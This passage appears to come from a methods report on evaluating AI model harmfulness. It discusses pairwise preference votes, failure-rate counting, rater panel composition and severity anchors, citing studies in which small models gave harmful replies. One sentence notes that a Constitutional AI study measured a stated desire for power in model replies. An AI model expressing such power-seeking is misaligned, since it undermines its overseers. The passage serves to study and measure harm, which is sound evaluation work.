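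Elhassan and colleagues also propose an adjusted ranking. They reverse a vote if the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Several cautious models moved up and some persuasive but weaker ones moved down. If the 5,168 comparisons are typical, the method reverses only about 4% to 6% of votes. It doesn't change votes between two equally dangerous answers, so the top model may still be unsafe. They call the new order context-dependent and recommend reporting failure rates directly, which is more useful than adjusting the ranking.

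The main problem was the score's validity as a measure of safety, because the clinicians chose the answer they preferred overall. More clinicians answering the same question would have narrowed the 95% interval for GPT-OSS's score, which was 0.73 to 0.91, but would not have fixed this.

### Asking directly which answer is more harmful

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked about harm instead of overall preference. Each of 17 pairs of graduate students received 60 prompts from the conversations that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 study. The students gave every prompt to three small models and ranked the harmful replies from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful), marking harmless ones 0. After cleaning, 984 prompts remained.

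| Model | Share of replies rated harmful | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM | 49% | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 58% | 1.01 |
| MPT | 61% | 1.01 |

StableLM ranked as the least harmful, but students found about half of its replies harmful. A ranking alone would not have shown this, because it has no zero point. The students could also mark a reply as harmless, which made the result much more informative.

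StableLM may also have seemed safer partly because it was less capable. A model that can't write a usable plan for a robbery will look safer than one that can, even if neither refuses. StableLM's typical reply was the shortest of the three, and some of its replies were in Korean although all the prompts were in English. Mistral wrote less nonsense than the other two and sometimes gave detailed guidance for harmful actions.

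Two experts who co-wrote the paper also rated 85 of the prompts, and three large language models rated them all. Atil and colleagues compared the rankings using *rank-biased overlap*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two rankings share at each depth from the top.

| Who is compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Students and experts (85 prompts) | 0.66 |
| Experts and language models (85 prompts) | 0.44 to 0.57 |
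| Students and language models (all prompts) | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Language models with each other (all prompts) | 0.70 to 0.79 |

The language models agreed with one another more than with people, and they found fewer replies harmful. Using only the models as raters would therefore underestimate harm by the students' standard.

The agreement between people is harder to assess. Two random rankings of three harmful replies would score about 0.67 on a simple version of this measure. Replies rated 0 change that baseline, so it isn't clear how far the agreement of 0.66 is above chance. The students also knew that part of their grade depended on agreeing with two graders, which may have raised that score.

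No two pairs of students judged the same prompts, so nobody can measure how well the pairs agreed. But each pair judged all three models, so the researchers could compare StableLM's average with the other models' averages separately for each pair and treat the results as 17 data points, like the separate scales for each rater described earlier.

### Rare failures

The small models failed so often that a modest number of comparisons could reveal a difference. Leading models fail much less often on ordinary requests, and comparisons are a poor way to detect such infrequent failures.

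Suppose model A never gives a harmful reply and model B gives one to 1% of requests. The models are otherwise equally good, and raters always notice the harm. A then wins all of that 1% and half of the remaining 99%, or 50.5% in total. It takes about 38,000 independent votes to shrink the 95% margin of error to half a percentage point, and even then the study has about an even chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would take roughly twice as many votes.

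| B's failure rate | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points | Votes before the margin equals A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35 | about 400 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3 | about 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.3 | about 3.8 million |

Comparisons measure safety poorly because 99% of the votes are between two harmless replies. Those votes provide no information about safety, and their random variation obscures the few that do.

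Counting harmful replies avoids this. If a model gives no harmful replies in 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of no failures in 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing that B fails more often than A takes about 600 replies from each model, enough to expect six failures from B and none from A.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 1.24% of the harmful requests and Claude Opus 4 on 2.73%. If the models were otherwise equal, the safer one would win 50.7% of comparisons and lead by only 5 rating points, although it failed less than half as often. It would take about 17,000 votes to reduce the margin of error to the size of that lead. Counting failures directly would take only about 670 requests per model to reduce the margin of error to the size of the difference in failure rates.

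For a direct count to be reliable, the 300 trials must resemble the requests the model will receive and be reasonably independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests provide much less information than 300 different requests. The graders must also recognise harm. If they notice only 70% of harmful replies, finding none in 300 trials puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. Three graders who each notice 70% will together catch about 97% if their misses are independent.

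A small panel can assess safety well if it has the right expertise. A developer would learn more about a model's poisoning advice from five toxicologists checking 300 replies each than from thousands of votes on which reply is better.

Allowing ties can make a comparison study more informative about harm. Forcing a choice is usually better for measuring quality, as the earlier simulations found, but it adds noise here because most pairs contain no harm. If raters can answer that neither reply is harmful, the 600 pairs in the example should produce about 594 ties and six votes against B. The organiser should publish these counts, because counting the ties as half-wins would again show only a 3-point lead.

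Provoking the models also makes failures more common. If crowdworkers' hostile requests raise B's failure rate from 1% to 10%, about 400 votes are enough to reach the margin, instead of 38,000. But the result then applies only to hostile requests from people as skilled as those crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues said that their first harmlessness study had essentially measured average behaviour, and that they had yet to eliminate bad behaviour in the worst case. A small panel would almost certainly see no failures from a model that fails once in 10,000 replies, but that model would fail about 100 times a day if it gave a million replies a day.

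### Harms that some raters don't see

A count of failures also depends on who decides what is harmful. Askell and colleagues warned that this varies between people and cultures, and with who is using the assistant and where. The harmlessness data in the later 2022 study came largely from a narrow group. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of all the study's data, mostly through a platform where the researchers had invited US-based workers. The crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of choices between replies, which covered both helpfulness and harm.

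The clinical study offers more recent but indirect evidence. In urology, ratings of accuracy and harmlessness made up 33.6% of the combined explanatory power of safety and surface features, compared with 45.9% in internal medicine. Urologists may give less weight to safety when they choose, or their questions may have produced fewer dangerous answers. Elhassan and colleagues suggest that failure rates could also differ by country or type of clinician, but they report only the average across raters from 28 countries, so their results can't show whether the rates differ.

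A small panel may include nobody from a group that could recognise a particular harm. The table shows how often this would happen if the panel were chosen at random.

| Group's share of the population | 5 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

Suppose one person in ten recognises a coded insult. Most randomly chosen panels of five would include nobody who does, and all five raters could sincerely agree that a reply containing it was harmless. Real panels may miss the insult more often, because researchers often recruit colleagues with similar backgrounds.

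Even if the panel includes members of the group, averaging may hide their judgment. Model A leads model B by only 35 points if B uses the insult in every reply, the 10% of raters who recognise it always choose A, and the rest choose at random. Reporting the results by group would show that some raters chose A every time.

For a safety study, it makes sense to recruit people for the harms they can recognise, because a random panel may not include them. A test of medical advice might need a pharmacist, and a test of insults might need several people from each community the insults target, since members of a community will disagree with each other. If one rater describes a credible danger that the others missed, the organiser should have someone investigate it rather than let the majority outvote it.

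### Ordering responses by severity

Comparisons are more useful for finding the worst of the harmful responses a study has already identified. Giving each of 40 responses the 20 appearances discussed earlier would take about 400 comparisons, which a few well-chosen experts could make in a reasonable time.

The question should name the harm, such as "Which reply would be more likely to injure someone who followed it?" Raters also need instructions about what to ignore. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) rates helpfulness separately from safety and describes levels from 0 to 3 in words. A simple refusal gets 0 for helpfulness, and raters may not raise a reply's helpfulness score because it discourages harm. Raters in a severity study similarly need to ignore how well a reply is written, so that they don't judge a dangerous reply as milder because of its good writing.

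The organiser can then add *anchors*, example responses whose severity experts have already agreed on. Suppose a panel's severity scale includes three of them, and a higher score means more harm:

| Anchor | Severity score (logits) |
|---|---|
| A tactless joke | −1.5 |
| Advice that could delay necessary treatment | 0.0 |
| Usable instructions for poisoning someone | 2.0 |

Raters would judge a new response with a score of 0.8 to be worse than the delayed-treatment advice about 69% of the time, and worse than the poisoning instructions about 23% of the time. If the developer has decided that anything worse than the delayed-treatment advice must be fixed before release, this response probably needs fixing. The developer has to justify that threshold separately, because the comparisons only show where responses fall relative to it.

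Anchors also link the scales of different studies, as shared models did earlier. Atil and colleagues' study had no anchors, so a reply's number depended on the other replies it was compared with. The same robbery instructions would receive a 1 if the other two replies were harmless, and a 3 if both were harmful but milder. An average of such numbers can therefore understate how harmful a model's worst replies are.

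A refusal can serve as an anchor too. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* used one scale to measure traits such as a stated desire for power, and set its zero at the reply "I can't help you with that", so a positive score meant a better response than a flat refusal. A program trained to predict choices supplied the judgments, so human raters had not confirmed where responses fell relative to the refusal.

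A severity scale doesn't measure the amount of harm. If one response scores 2 logits above another, raters pick it as the more harmful about 88% of the time, which doesn't mean it is twice as damaging. The scale also doesn't measure how often a model produces such responses. A developer deciding what to fix first needs that frequency as well as the severity order, since a moderately harmful reply that appears in 1% of conversations may injure more people than a terrible one that appears once in a million.
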